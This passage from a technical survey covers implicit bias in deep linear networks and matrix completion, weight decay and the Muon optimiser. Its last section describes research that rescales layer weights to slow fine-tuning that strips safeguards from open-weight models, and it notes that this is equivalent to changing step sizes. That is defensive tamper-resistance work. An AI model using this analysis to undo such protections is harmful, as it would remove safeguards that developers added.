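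This theorem gives counterexamples to the nuclear-norm conjecture. In one, W is a 4×4 symmetric matrix whose known entries are 1 at position (1, 3) and 100 at positions (1, 4) and (2, 3), along with their mirror images. The other entries, including the diagonal, are unknown. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialisation converges to the rank-one completion uuᵀ with u = (1, 100, 1, 100), whose nuclear norm is 20,002, although there is a rank-two completion with a nuclear norm of 400.

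A 2×2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?) is enough to show that a small start need not lead to the smallest nuclear norm. At zero, the negative gradient −G has rows (1, 2) and (2, 0), and its top eigenvector has two positive entries. The gradient vanishes at only one rank-one matrix reachable from there, and that matrix has 4 in the missing place. As the start shrinks, the network therefore fills in 4, which gives a nuclear norm of 5, although filling in 1 would give 4. The theorem also applies to networks with separate layers, because stacking the two layers on top of each other puts the network into the form UUᵀ.

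The theory also explains the experiments on depth. If μ_1 and μ_2 are the two largest eigenvalues of −G at zero and α is the scale of the initialisation, a two-layer network reaches a rank-one solution with an error of order at least α^(1−μ_2/μ_1). When the eigenvalues are close, the exponent is close to zero, so even a tiny α leaves a large error. Li and colleagues prove that, under additional regularity conditions, the error is of order α for networks with three or more layers initialised at a multiple of the identity.

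### Fitting three entries can drive every norm to infinity

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, give an example that rules out all norms and quasi-norms at once. The observed entries are 1, 1 and 0, and the fourth is w:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | w (missing) | 1 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 0 |

Every exact fit has determinant w·0 − 1·1 = −1, so the product of its singular values is 1. Both equal 1 when w = 0, and for large w they are about w and 1/w. The nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms, and all the Schatten quasi-norms, are smallest at w = 0. The exact fits approach rank one only as w grows without bound.

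Under gradient flow with at least two balanced layers, the determinant of W never changes sign. The exponent 2 − 2/L in the singular-value equation is at least 1, so a singular value approaching zero slows down too much to reach it in finite time. If the determinant is positive at the start, it remains positive, even though every exact fit has a negative determinant.

Suppose such a run has brought the off-diagonal entries very close to 1 and the lower right entry to a small number c. Because the determinant is still positive, wc must be larger than about 1. So c is positive and w is larger than about 1/c. The loss is at least ½c², which means that

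w is at least about 1/√(2 × loss).

At a loss of 0.00005, w is at least about 100. Each hundredfold reduction in the loss raises this lower bound tenfold. If the loss goes to zero, w and every norm of W go to infinity, while the distance from W to the nearest rank-one matrix goes to zero.

Starting with a smaller W does not prevent this, since multiplying W by a positive number does not change the sign of its determinant. For many common random initialisations, the determinant is positive with probability one half. Razin and Cohen prove that the loss does go to zero for two layers when W starts at αI with α at most 1. In their experiments, the loss also approached zero with deeper networks and random initialisations.

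If the determinant starts negative, w can remain finite. For example, if the layers are balanced and their initial product has α in both off-diagonal entries and zeros on the diagonal, the diagonal entries stay at zero and training converges to w = 0, the solution with the smallest norms.

The example does not depend on the exact values. If the off-diagonal observations are z and z′, both positive, and the lower right one is ε > 0 instead of 0, a positive determinant requires w to be at least zz′/ε at any exact fit. For the matrix with rows (?, 2) and (2, 1), half of all random starts therefore lead to a missing entry of at least 4, however small those starts are, and cannot reach the least-nuclear-norm answer of 1.

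Razin and Cohen say their main example does not formally refute the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues, because it may not satisfy the conjecture's technical assumptions. The conjecture applies only if the weights have a finite limit. Li and colleagues give a counterexample that does satisfy the assumptions.

Razin and Cohen suggest that rank describes the implicit regularisation better than any norm does. They also completed low-rank arrays with three and four indices, using a factorisation that corresponds to a type of nonlinear network. Gradient descent from small initial values again tended towards low rank, as rank is defined for such arrays.

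### Where norms predict the answer

The results against norms concern general statements, and the nuclear norm still gives the right answer in several settings.

- **Commuting measurements.** Arora and colleagues extend the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues to any depth, for layers that start at αI. As before, they assume that the limit exists and fits the data.
- **Enough well-spread measurements.** Razin and Cohen cite earlier work by Li, Ma and Zhang that supports the conjecture when there are enough measurements and they approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. In such cases the solutions of least nuclear norm and least rank usually coincide, so this evidence does not separate the two explanations.
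- **Some disconnected observations.** *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) calls observations connected if a path through shared rows and columns links any two of them. In its experiments, connected observations led to the lowest-rank solution. Disconnected ones generally led to neither the lowest rank nor the least nuclear norm, but in certain cases they did lead to the least nuclear norm.

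The rank explanation can fail even in a small disconnected example. Suppose the two diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix are 1 and 2 and the others are missing. Setting both missing entries to √2 gives a matrix of rank one. But if the layers start at αI, they remain diagonal at every depth, so those entries stay at zero and the result has rank two. Its nuclear norm is 3, the smallest possible for this diagonal.

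Arora and colleagues use a similar construction to rule out Schatten quasi-norms as a general explanation of the effect of depth. Changing the missing entries from 0 towards √2 leaves the nuclear norm at 3 but lowers every Schatten quasi-norm with p below 1, and gradient flow does not make this change. An explicit penalty on the layers' weights would favour a lower quasi-norm of this kind, so the implicit regularisation of a deep network is not simply a weak version of that penalty.

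So neither "least nuclear norm" nor "least rank" correctly describes the solution gradient flow finds in general. The greedy procedure is a closer description, because it adds rank only when doing so can reduce the error left at the current rank. But it can miss a solution of lower rank, and the proof of its later phases depends on conditions that the diagonal example does not satisfy for general starting points.

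### What a finite step size does

Most of these theorems concern gradient flow. Gunasekar and colleagues note that finite steps can change which solution training reaches, because the path of gradient flow lies on a curved surface and a straight step leaves it. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) analyses finite steps for layers that start at a small multiple of the identity. In Razin and Cohen's example, the growing spectral norm also limits the step size. The estimates below are inferences from the 2/sharpness rule, not published measurements.

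When two layers fit the three known entries exactly and put w in the missing place, the loss has curvature at least |w| along a change to one of the two off-diagonal entries, however the product is split between the layers. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) states the 2/sharpness rule for a class of losses that includes all polynomials. By this rule, gradient descent with step size η can almost never converge to an exact fit with |w| above 2/η, which is 200 for η = 0.01.

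Runs with a positive determinant reach the edge of stability before they fit the data exactly. With L balanced layers and a large w, the sharpness is about w^(2−2/L). The factor L is absent because the loss does not contain the entry w itself. Solving the gradient-flow equations for large w gives approximately

w ≈ ((2L + 2)t)^(L/(2L+2)),

which is a cube root of time for two layers. The table shows when the sharpness reaches 2/η at η = 0.01, not counting the time the weights need to grow from a small start.

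| Depth | w when the sharpness reaches 2/η | Approximate number of updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 130 million |
| 3 | 53 | 500,000 |
| 4 | 34 | 68,000 |

With two layers, training time is likely to limit the growth of w long before the curvature does. In deeper networks, the curvature can matter much sooner. Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, errors in the off-diagonal entries begin to oscillate and gradient flow is no longer a good approximation.

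If two layers both start at the same multiple of the identity, each remains the transpose of the other at any step size. Their product is then positive semidefinite and can never be an exact fit. As long as w stays near 200, the loss cannot fall much below 10⁻⁵. If the layers do not start as transposes of each other, a finite step can make the determinant negative, and the run could then converge to an exact fit with a finite w.

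Razin and Cohen's experiments are compatible with this reasoning but do not test it. Razin and Cohen plotted w against the loss for several depths, step sizes and initialisations. All the runs followed the same curve at first and then left it at different points, after which w grew less as the loss fell. w grew more in runs with smaller steps and smaller initialisations, but Razin and Cohen reduced the two together, so the experiments do not separate their effects. Their partial explanation concerns imbalance between the layers, and they did not report the sharpness.

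In the 4×4 counterexample of Li and colleagues, a finite step size can rule out the low-rank solution. For the half-squared loss on the six observed entries, the rank-one completion has a sharpness of about 10,003 and is stable only for step sizes up to 0.0002. The completion of least nuclear norm, factored as UUᵀ, has a sharpness of about 201 and is stable up to 0.0099. At η = 0.001, gradient descent therefore cannot settle at the rank-one completion, which gradient flow selects, but it could settle at the completion of least nuclear norm. The stability rule does not determine whether it would get there from a small initialisation.

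### Entropy and bounded factors

Recent work asks whether the number of weight settings that compute a map could also create a preference. Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, measure the volume of the set of balanced layers that compute a given W, and define the entropy of W as the logarithm of that volume. If W is square and has full rank and distinct singular values σ_1, σ_2, …, its entropy is a constant plus

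½ Σ_{i<j} ln[(σ_i² − σ_j²) / (σ_i^(2/L) − σ_j^(2/L))].

For a 2×2 matrix and two layers, this is ½ ln(σ_1 + σ_2), so the volume of balanced factorisations grows as the square root of the nuclear norm. At a fixed nuclear norm, the volume is the same whether the singular values are nearly equal or very unequal. At least in this case, then, the volume does not explain why gradient flow tends towards low rank. The greedy growth of singular values does not depend on this volume.

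In *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network*, Chen, Kotwal and Menon (2025) study how this entropy competes with the loss. For losses that depend symmetrically on the singular values, they prove that every equilibrium is a minimum of the combined quantity. The singular values do not repel one another there, unlike in many random matrix models. A completion loss depends on particular entries, so these theorems do not cover it. Menon and Yu also note that their framework does not yet include stochastic gradient descent.

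Another approach changes the model to make the preference for low rank less sensitive to the starting point and step size. *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (2025) writes the matrix as UDVᵀ, where D is diagonal. After each update, the method scales U and V back if their Frobenius norms exceed a fixed bound. The entries of D can still grow, so the bound does not restrict which matrices the model can represent. In the paper's experiments, this factorisation found solutions of exactly low rank over a wide range of starting points and step sizes, while the usual two-factor model found solutions of only approximately low rank.

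## Limiting layer norms directly: weight decay and the Muon optimiser

Small starting weights and large steps limit the layers' norms only indirectly, and in some matrix completion problems the norms still grow without bound. Weight decay shrinks every layer slightly at each update. The Muon optimiser, which developers of large language models use widely, fixes the spectral norm of each update. Together they put a direct, hard limit on the spectral norm of every layer.

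### Weight decay as a penalty on the product

In its penalty form, weight decay adds the squared Frobenius norm of every layer to the loss:

½‖W_L…W_1 − Φ‖_F² + (λ/2L)(‖W_1‖_F² + … + ‖W_L‖_F²).

The penalty adds (λ/L)W_i to the gradient for layer i. At a critical point this term cancels the rest of the gradient, so with G = W − Φ,

(W_L…W_{i+1})ᵀ G (W_{i−1}…W_1)ᵀ = −(λ/L)W_i.

As in the proof of the conservation law, multiplying the equation for layer i+1 on the left by W_{i+1}ᵀ and the equation for layer i on the right by W_iᵀ makes their left sides equal. The right sides must then be equal too, so W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} = W_iW_iᵀ. Every critical point, including every minimum, is therefore balanced. Under gradient flow, any initial imbalance W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} − W_iW_iᵀ stays constant without weight decay, but shrinks as e^(−2λt/L) with it.

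If W has singular values σ_1, σ_2, …, each balanced layer has singular values σ_j^(1/L) and squared Frobenius norm Σ_j σ_j^(2/L). No other factorisation of W has a smaller average. By an inequality of Horn, Σ_j σ_j^(2/L) is at most the sum over j of the products of the layers' j-th singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. The AM-GM inequality bounds each of those products by the average of the layers' squared j-th singular values. Minimising over the layers is therefore equivalent to minimising

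½‖W − Φ‖_F² + (λ/2) Σ_j σ_j^(2/L)

over W alone. The sum is the Schatten quasi-norm with p = 2/L, raised to the power p. It is the nuclear norm for two layers, and it approaches the rank as L grows. For the example matrix with singular values 3 and 1, it is 4 with two layers, 3.08 with three and close to 2 in very deep networks.

### When the solution collapses to zero

Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, use this equivalence to find the end-to-end solution. For given singular values, W is closest to Φ when the two matrices share their singular vectors. The problem then splits into a separate one for each singular value m of Φ, which is to find the s ≥ 0 that minimises

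½(m − s)² + (λ/2)s^(2/L).

With two layers, the solution is m − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With three or more, the penalty has infinite slope at s = 0, so zero is always a local minimum. A second local minimum can exist at a positive s, but it has the lower loss only if m exceeds

(1 − 1/L)·λ^(L/(2L−2))·(1 − 2/L)^(−(L−2)/(2L−2)).

For L = 3 and λ = 1, the objective for scalar weights is ½(m − w_3w_2w_1)² + (1/6)(w_1² + w_2² + w_3²), and the threshold for the target m is (2/3)·3^(1/4) ≈ 0.88. The best fit is 0 for any smaller target and jumps to about 0.44, half the target, at the threshold. The table gives the corresponding values at other depths, all for λ = 1. Its last column shows the fit to the example matrix.

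| Depth L | Fitted as zero | Smallest non-zero fit | Fit to singular values 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 0.5 | no minimum size | 2.50 and 0.50 |
| 3 | below 0.88 | 0.44 | 2.76 and 0.61 |
| 4 | below 0.94 | 0.63 | 2.85 and 0.70 |
| 10 | below 0.99 | 0.88 | 2.96 and 0.89 |

Deeper networks discard more of the small singular values but shrink the remaining ones less. Kamber and Parhi prove that the end-to-end solution is unique unless a singular value of Φ lies exactly at the threshold, which happens only for a set of targets with zero volume. If ‖Φ‖ is below the threshold, the solution is zero. For the example matrix and three layers, this happens when λ exceeds about 5.15.

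Gradient descent can also end at zero when a better solution exists. With three equal weights w, a target of 3 and λ = 1, the weights grow only if (3 − w³)w exceeds ⅓, which requires w to be above about 0.11. From a smaller start they decay to zero, although the best product is 2.76. Weight decay therefore combines poorly with a very small initialisation in networks with three or more layers. Kamber and Parhi tested their threshold on random targets with three- and four-layer networks, and had to search extensively over training settings at every λ because of such local minima.

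### Equally sharp minima

In a network with one weight per layer, weight decay makes all the global minima equally sharp. If the best product is not zero and every weight has size w, Kamber and Parhi's formula, converted to the half-squared loss, gives the Hessian

- L − 1 eigenvalues equal to 2λ/L,
- one eigenvalue equal to L·w^(2L−2) − λ + 2λ/L.

For three layers, λ = 1 and a target of 3, w is about 1.40 and the eigenvalues are 0.67, 0.67 and 11.3. The four global minima differ only in the signs of the weights, and all are stable for step sizes up to about 0.177. Above that, only the minimum at zero, where every eigenvalue is ⅓, can still attract a set of starting points with positive volume.

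Kamber and Parhi prove only for scalar factorisation that the Hessian has the same spectrum at every global minimum, but a symmetry argument extends the result to matrices when the end-to-end solution is unique. Any two balanced factorisations of the same W differ only by rotations or reflections of the hidden layers. These change neither the loss nor the penalty, and they preserve distances between weight settings, so the Hessian has the same eigenvalues at both factorisations. Kamber and Parhi also give a lower bound on the trace of the Hessian and leave open whether a flat minimum attains it. By the same symmetry, either every global minimum attains the bound or none does.

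Any given step size is therefore below the stability limit of all the global minima or of none, so it no longer selects among them. This may help explain why explicit regularisation seems to break the edge-of-stability phenomenon, an observation by Liang and co-authors (2025) that Kamber and Parhi cite.

### Spectral-norm penalties and spectral normalisation

Two earlier methods target the spectral norm. Yoshida and Miyato (2017) penalised the squared spectral norm of each layer. In a two-layer linear network, ‖W_1‖² + ‖W_2‖² equals the sharpness of an unregularised minimum, so this penalty favours flat minima. With the same coefficient λ/2L as above, the smallest total penalty over all factorisations of W is (λ/2)‖W‖^(2/L), which depends only on the largest singular value of W. For the example matrix with two layers and λ = 1, the penalty lowers the singular value 3 to 2.5 and leaves 1 unchanged,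 whereas weight decay also lowers 1 to 0.5.

Miyato and co-authors (2018) introduced spectral normalisation to stabilise the training of image generators. It divides each layer by an estimate of its spectral norm, so every layer has norm 1 and the product has norm at most 1. A deep linear network with this constraint and no separate scale factor cannot fit a target that stretches any vector.

### Muon's updates

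Muon, which Jordan and co-authors introduced in 2024, changes the update instead of the loss. It keeps a running average, called momentum, of each layer's gradients and replaces it with the nearest orthogonal matrix. If the momentum has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, the replacement is its polar factor UVᵀ, which has the same singular vectors but with every non-zero singular value set to 1. With step size η and no weight decay, each update is −ηUVᵀ, which has spectral norm η regardless of the gradient's size.

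Without momentum, UVᵀ is computed from the gradient itself, and the update is the steepest descent step in the spectral norm. Among all matrices D with ‖D‖ ≤ 1, UVᵀ has the largest inner product with the gradient, and this inner product equals the gradient's nuclear norm. Replacing the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm in the same argument gives ordinary gradient descent.

Muon's fixed update size speeds up the slow early training of deep networks, but it also keeps the weights from settling at a solution. Under gradient flow, ten equal scalar weights take about 12.5 million units of time to grow from 0.1 to the solution at 1. Muon adds η to every weight at each update, so at η = 0.01 the weights reach the solution in 90 updates. Near the solution, each update still moves them by η, so they jump back and forth across it. To converge, Muon needs a step size that shrinks during training.

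### Why weight decay limits the spectral norm under Muon

With Muon, developers use decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights separately instead of adding a penalty to the gradient. If O is the orthogonalised momentum, the update is

new W = (1 − ηλ)W − ηO.

Because ‖O‖ is at most 1, the triangle inequality gives ‖new W‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + η, provided ηλ is at most 1. Subtracting 1/λ from both sides turns this into

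‖new W‖ − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(‖W‖ − 1/λ).

A layer whose norm is at most 1/λ therefore stays within that limit, and any excess above it shrinks exponentially. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, for example, a layer that starts with norm 20 comes within 0.1 of the limit of 10 after about 2,300 updates. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove this for any norm and any update of bounded size. Gradient descent has no such fixed limit, because a large enough gradient can outweigh the decay at any norm.

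The bound ‖W‖ ≤ 1/λ does not depend on the loss, but Chen and colleagues interpret Muon as minimising the loss subject to that bound. If the weights and momentum stop changing, λW must equal −O. In every direction where the gradient has not vanished, W then has a singular value of exactly 1/λ, and a gradient descent step would push it past the limit. For smooth losses, noise of bounded variance and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, they prove that Muon converges to points satisfying the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for constrained problems. In a non-convex problem such as a deep linear network, such a point need not be a minimum.

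*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes another derivation, by Sfyraki and Wang (2025). The update is a weighted average of the current W and −O/λ, with weights 1 − ηλ and ηλ. −O/λ is the point on the boundary of the allowed region where a linear approximation of the loss is lowest. Moving part of the way towards this point is a step of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an older method for constrained problems. *LionMuon* (2026) alternates these steps with updates that use only the sign of each entry. Those updates impose a looser constraint, limiting each entry of W to 1/λ, so the method can also reach solutions outside Muon's region.

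For two layers with 1/λ = √2, the product has norm at most 2, and the constrained optimum lowers only the singular values above 2. The table compares each method's global optimum for a two-layer network and the example matrix.

| Method | Fit to singular values 3 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, λ = 1 | 2.5 and 0.5 |
| Spectral-norm penalty, λ = 1 | 2.5 and 1 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 and 1 |
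| Muon with decoupled weight decay, 1/λ = √2 | 2 and 1 |

The limit on the layer norms also bounds the curvature, but usually too loosely to be useful. With four layers and λ = 0.1, each layer can have norm 10, which makes the first part of the smoothness constant K 4 million. To keep the norms below 1.2, λ would have to be about 0.83, and the network could then fit only targets with a spectral norm up to 2.07.

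### Stability in the spectral norm

The 2/sharpness rule needs a different definition of sharpness when the update is not a multiple of the gradient. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) gives one for any norm. For spectral descent, the size of a change to the network is the largest spectral norm among the changes to its layers. The generalised sharpness S is the largest second derivative of the loss along a change of size 1.

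At a balanced minimum of a deep linear network, working out this maximum gives

S = L² Σ_j σ_j^(2−2/L).

For two layers and the example matrix, S is 16, compared with an ordinary sharpness of 6. All the singular values contribute to S because a change of spectral norm 1 can move every singular direction by one unit at once.

Islamov and colleagues first analyse a version of spectral descent that multiplies the polar factors by g, the sum of the nuclear norms of the layers' gradients. One update changes the loss by exactly

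−η(1 − ηD/2)g²,

where D is the average curvature along the step. The loss therefore falls if and only if D is below 2/η. If the loss is quadratic with a positive definite Hessian, D never exceeds S, and gradient descent converges from every start when η is below 2/S. Above 2/S, Islamov and colleagues prove divergence only for starts on a particular line.

They found the same threshold in nonlinear networks. In a fully connected network trained on images and a transformer trained on Shakespeare's text, their estimate of S rose during training and then stayed at or slightly above 2/η. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the ordinary sharpness stayed far below that value. In another run, they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation at several points during training. Training on the approximation was stable if they switched before S reached the threshold and diverged if they switched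 afterwards.

Zaika and Shumaylov (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, show that the rule is weaker than its Euclidean version. They prove that a step size above 2/S is guaranteed to cause divergence from almost every starting point, for all positive definite quadratics, only if the norm comes from an inner product, as the Frobenius norm does. With other norms, descent above 2/S always diverges from a set of starting points with positive volume, but it may converge from another such set. In one of their two-dimensional examples, 2/S is 4/3, but descent converges from about a third of the starting directions at step sizes up to 2. Their theorems assume a smooth norm, so they do not directly cover the spectral norm, which is not smooth where singular values coincide.

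Muon itself omits the factor g, so its effective step size is η/g and its threshold is 2g/η. Both g and the threshold tend to zero as a run approaches a minimum, so at a fixed η every minimum with positive S is unstable. For the loss ½Sx², a typical run ends up alternating between two points a distance η apart. If these points are x = η/2 and −η/2, then g is Sη/2 and the threshold 2g/η equals S. Islamov and colleagues found that normalised spectral descent on CIFAR-10 also stayed near this moving threshold.

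*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, by Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), seems to contradict these results, but both findings can be correct because its measure of sharpness differs from S. They trained a tanh network with five hidden layers on a small part of CIFAR-10, using momentum of 0.9. Muon stayed well above a threshold that limits Adam and RMSprop, but it did not diverge. Their measure treats the orthogonalisation as multiplication by a fixed matrix, while in Muon that matrix changes with the gradient. They suggest that Muon's updates line up poorly with the steepest directions of their measure, and they leave Muon's exact stability limit open.

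### Regression and factorisation without a preference for low rank

Gradient flow from small weights learns the largest singular values first, so it tends towards low rank. Muon removes this ordering. Take two layers that start at a tiny multiple of the identity, with the fully observed target diag(3, 1). The gradient's polar factor is minus the identity, so both diagonal entries of each layer grow at the same speed. The smaller target value is fitted first, when its entries reach 1, and the larger one later, when its entries reach √3.

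Several papers from 2026 report this effect more generally. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) cites Rhee and co-authors, who found that Muon avoids the slow passage from one saddle point to the next in matrix factorisation, and Vasudeva and co-authors, who found that spectral descent learns principal components at equal rates in linear and deep linear models. The paper itself studies a linear transformer that must combine a subject and a relation to recall a fact. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, gradient flow took about twice as long to learn the subjects as the relations, while spectral descent learned both in almost the same time.

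Learning everything at once is not always an advantage. Dragutinović and co-authors (2026) found that a simplified Muon can be worse at discovering structure that several tasks share, and more likely to rely on misleading features.

When the data don't determine W uniquely, Muon can also end at a different solution from gradient descent. Suppose a single layer W starts at zero and only has to satisfy 2W_11 + W_22 = 5. Gradient descent converges to diag(2, 1), the exact fit with the smallest Frobenius norm. Muon's updates are multiples of the identity, so it approaches diag(5/3, 5/3), the fit with the smallest spectral norm. The fit with the smallest nuclear norm is diag(2.5, 0).

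Muon fills in missing entries even with a single layer. If the target matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, ?), and W starts at zero and takes small steps, the gradient is a symmetric matrix with a zero in the missing place. Its determinant is therefore negative until the off-diagonal entries are fitted. The polar factor of such a 2×2 matrix is a reflection, whose diagonal entries sum to zero. The diagonal entries of W also sum to zero throughout training, so when the top-left entry reaches 1, the missing entry reaches −1. This is again the completion of least spectral norm. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small start gives 0 with one layer and 4 with two.

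These examples do not prove that Muon always finds the fit of least spectral norm. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, a paper written almost entirely by an AI system, Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) argue more generally that Muon favours a flat spectrum, with nearly equal singular values. In their matrix-sensing experiments, Muon's solutions differed from those of least nuclear norm and from those that gradient descent found with updates of the same size.

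Their theory is weaker evidence. The gradient vanishes at an exact fit, so they analyse a modified flow that moves W along the set of exact fits, in the direction of minus its polar factor. Where W has full rank, this polar factor is the gradient of the nuclear norm, so the modified flow itself lowers the nuclear norm, and analysing it cannot rule out a preference for a small nuclear norm. Beneventano and colleagues prove only that the spectrum flattens under a condition that depends on the measurements. In their small experiments, Muon did better than the AdamW optimiser on a language model and worse on an image model.

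### Which margin Muon maximises

In separable classification, gradient descent on a single layer converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution for the Frobenius norm. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, show that Muon with exact orthogonalisation maximises the margin for the spectral norm instead. When W is rescaled to ‖W‖ = 1, its smallest margin on any example approaches the largest value that any matrix with spectral norm at most 1 can achieve.

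A single example with input diag(2, 1) and label +1 shows the difference. The margin is 2W_11 + W_22. Gradient descent from zero makes W a growing multiple of diag(2, 1), the Frobenius direction, while exact Muon makes it a growing multiple of the identity, the spectral direction.

Practical versions of Muon do not compute the polar factor exactly, because a singular value decomposition of a large matrix is slow. They divide the momentum by its Frobenius norm plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁷, which prevents division by zero. They then apply a Newton–Schulz iteration five times. Each iteration replaces every singular value s with

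3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵,

which moves most singular values close to 1 but never makes them all exactly 1. The result never exceeds about 1.20, so with weight decay the limit on the layer's norm becomes roughly 1.2/λ.

Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that this approximation changes the eventual result. For any fixed number of iterations and any fixed ε > 0, a single-layer classifier converges to the Frobenius maximum margin if the step size is small enough. As the loss approaches zero, the gradient becomes much smaller than ε, so dividing by the norm plus ε no longer brings the gradient's norm close to 1. The singular values that enter the polynomial are then so small that only its linear term matters. Five iterations multiply them all by 3.4445⁵, or about 485, which preserves their ratios, so the update becomes an ordinary gradient step with step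 size 485η/ε. They show that the remaining differences from gradient descent add up to a finite amount, so the weights stay within a bounded distance of those from a gradient descent run while both sets of weights grow without bound.

The theorem describes a very late stage of training. At the usual settings, the gradient must fall to around 10⁻¹⁰ before the polynomial is close to linear. For the logistic loss, inputs of norm at most 1 and no momentum, the theorem also requires η below about 8×10⁻¹⁰. Wu and colleagues tested the diag(2, 1) example with the exponential loss, for which the condition on η is different. At η = 0.05, which is still above the theorem's limit, the ratio of the two weights moved towards 2 over 500,000 updates, and did so earlier when ε was larger. The Frobenius bias therefore appears outside the theorem's range, but a practical training run may stop long before it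 matters.

Removing ε does not restore the spectral margin. In the same example with ε = 0, five iterations of the standard polynomial give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, so the smaller entry of the input receives the larger weight. This direction maximises neither margin. More iterations do not help, because the iterates of the standard polynomial do not converge to 1.

Wu and colleagues restore the spectral margin with the cubic polynomial (3s − s³)/2, which brings every singular value between 0 and 1 closer to 1. The number of iterations must grow with the logarithm of training time to keep up with the shrinking gradient. For the exponential loss, no momentum and step sizes proportional to 1/(t + 1), they prove that

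2·ln(t + 2)/ln 1.5

iterations at update t, rounded up, are enough for any fixed ε. The gap to the best spectral margin then shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. At update 300,000 the rule requires 63 iterations instead of the usual five. On five small synthetic datasets, this version followed exact Muon closely, while three iterations per update led towards the Frobenius margin. For the standard polynomial, they prove recovery only if ε also varies randomly in proportion to the gradient, and they leave the case of fixed ε open.

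Even with exact orthogonalisation, the spectral margin may not determine the classifier. If the only input is diag(1, 0) with label +1, every diagonal matrix with W_11 = 1 and W_22 between −1 and 1 has the largest possible margin. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, study which solution spectral descent selects in such cases and how well that solution predicts. In their model, each input is the sum of a low-rank signal that indicates its class and a rank-one pattern specific to that example. Some training labels are wrong, and a classifier can fit them only by memorising these patterns.

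In one experiment, Braun and colleagues used 100 examples and gave each label a 45 per cent chance of being wrong. When all the patterns shared one singular direction, spectral descent predicted new examples almost perfectly, while gradient descent was close to chance. When the patterns pointed in many directions, gradient descent predicted much better than spectral descent. They prove that, in both settings, a single step of spectral descent can fit all the training labels and predict well, and that further training can make the predictions worse.

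## Raising spectral norms to slow the fine-tuning of released models

Most of the methods described so far work well because spectral norms stay small. Conversely, someone can obstruct training by choosing weights that compute the same function but have a very large spectral norm.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, or train it further on new data. Fine-tuning can remove the model's safeguards, so developers have a reason to want to slow it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can roll back all the copies of a model once its weights are public. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, therefore alter the weights once, before release, so that the outputs stay the same but the loss becomes much sharper.

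### Smaller steps and uneven curvature

A network of two scalar layers with weights (1, 1) and a target of 1 has a sharpness of 2, so its largest stable step size is 1. Changing the weights to (10, 0.1) leaves their product at 1 but raises the sharpness to about 100, which reduces the largest stable step size to about 0.02.

A smaller step size does not necessarily mean more updates. For example, if the target changes to 1.1, one update with η = 0.01 takes (10, 0.1) to about (10.0001, 0.11), which fits almost exactly. Training becomes slow when some directions are much steeper than others.

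For example, let the target be the 2×2 identity and replace two identity layers with W_1 = diag(10, 1) and W_2 = diag(0.1, 1). By the two-layer sharpness formula, this changes the curvature from 2 for every entry of the product to values between 1.01 and 101. With the original layers and η = ½, one update removes nearly all of a small error in the upper right entry. With the new layers and η = 1/101, each update removes 1 per cent of that error, so reducing it by a factor of 100 takes about 460 updates.

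*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) notes that a high ratio of largest to smallest curvature is necessary but not sufficient for slow training. In the same example, an error in the upper left entry, where the curvature is 100.01, shrinks by 99 per cent in one update. The delay therefore depends on which directions must change for the new task.

SpecDef, a method by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, raises the spectral norms of selected layers of a large model. It multiplies a layer's largest singular values by a factor α and inserts a new linear layer next to it that divides the same directions by α. The two layers have no nonlinearity between them, so they form a two-layer linear network inside the model, and their product is the original layer.

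In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) consider models whose loss never changes when one group of weights is multiplied by α and another is divided by α. They prove that training the rescaled model by plain gradient descent with step size η is exactly equivalent to training the original with step size η/α² for the first group and ηα² for the second. With α = 10 and η = 0.01, the two step sizes are 0.0001 and 1. The result also holds for nonlinear models with this symmetry.

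### A lower bound for nonlinear networks

The curvature of a whole language model has no such simple formula, because the data and the nonlinearities also affect it. Rosati and colleagues instead bound the Hessian from below using a single layer B. They look at a block of the Hessian that contains the mixed second derivatives with respect to two other layers. In many architectures, at least one such block has the form ABC, where A and C depend on the data, the activations and the remaining weights. Since a matrix's spectral norm is at least that of any of its blocks, the Hessian H satisfies

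‖H‖ ≥ s_A · ‖B‖ · s_C · cos θ_1 · cos θ_2.

Here s_A and s_C are singular values of A and C, and the angles measure how well the top singular directions of B line up with the directions that A and C transmit. The bound holds for every choice of s_A and s_C, so we can choose the pair that makes it strongest.

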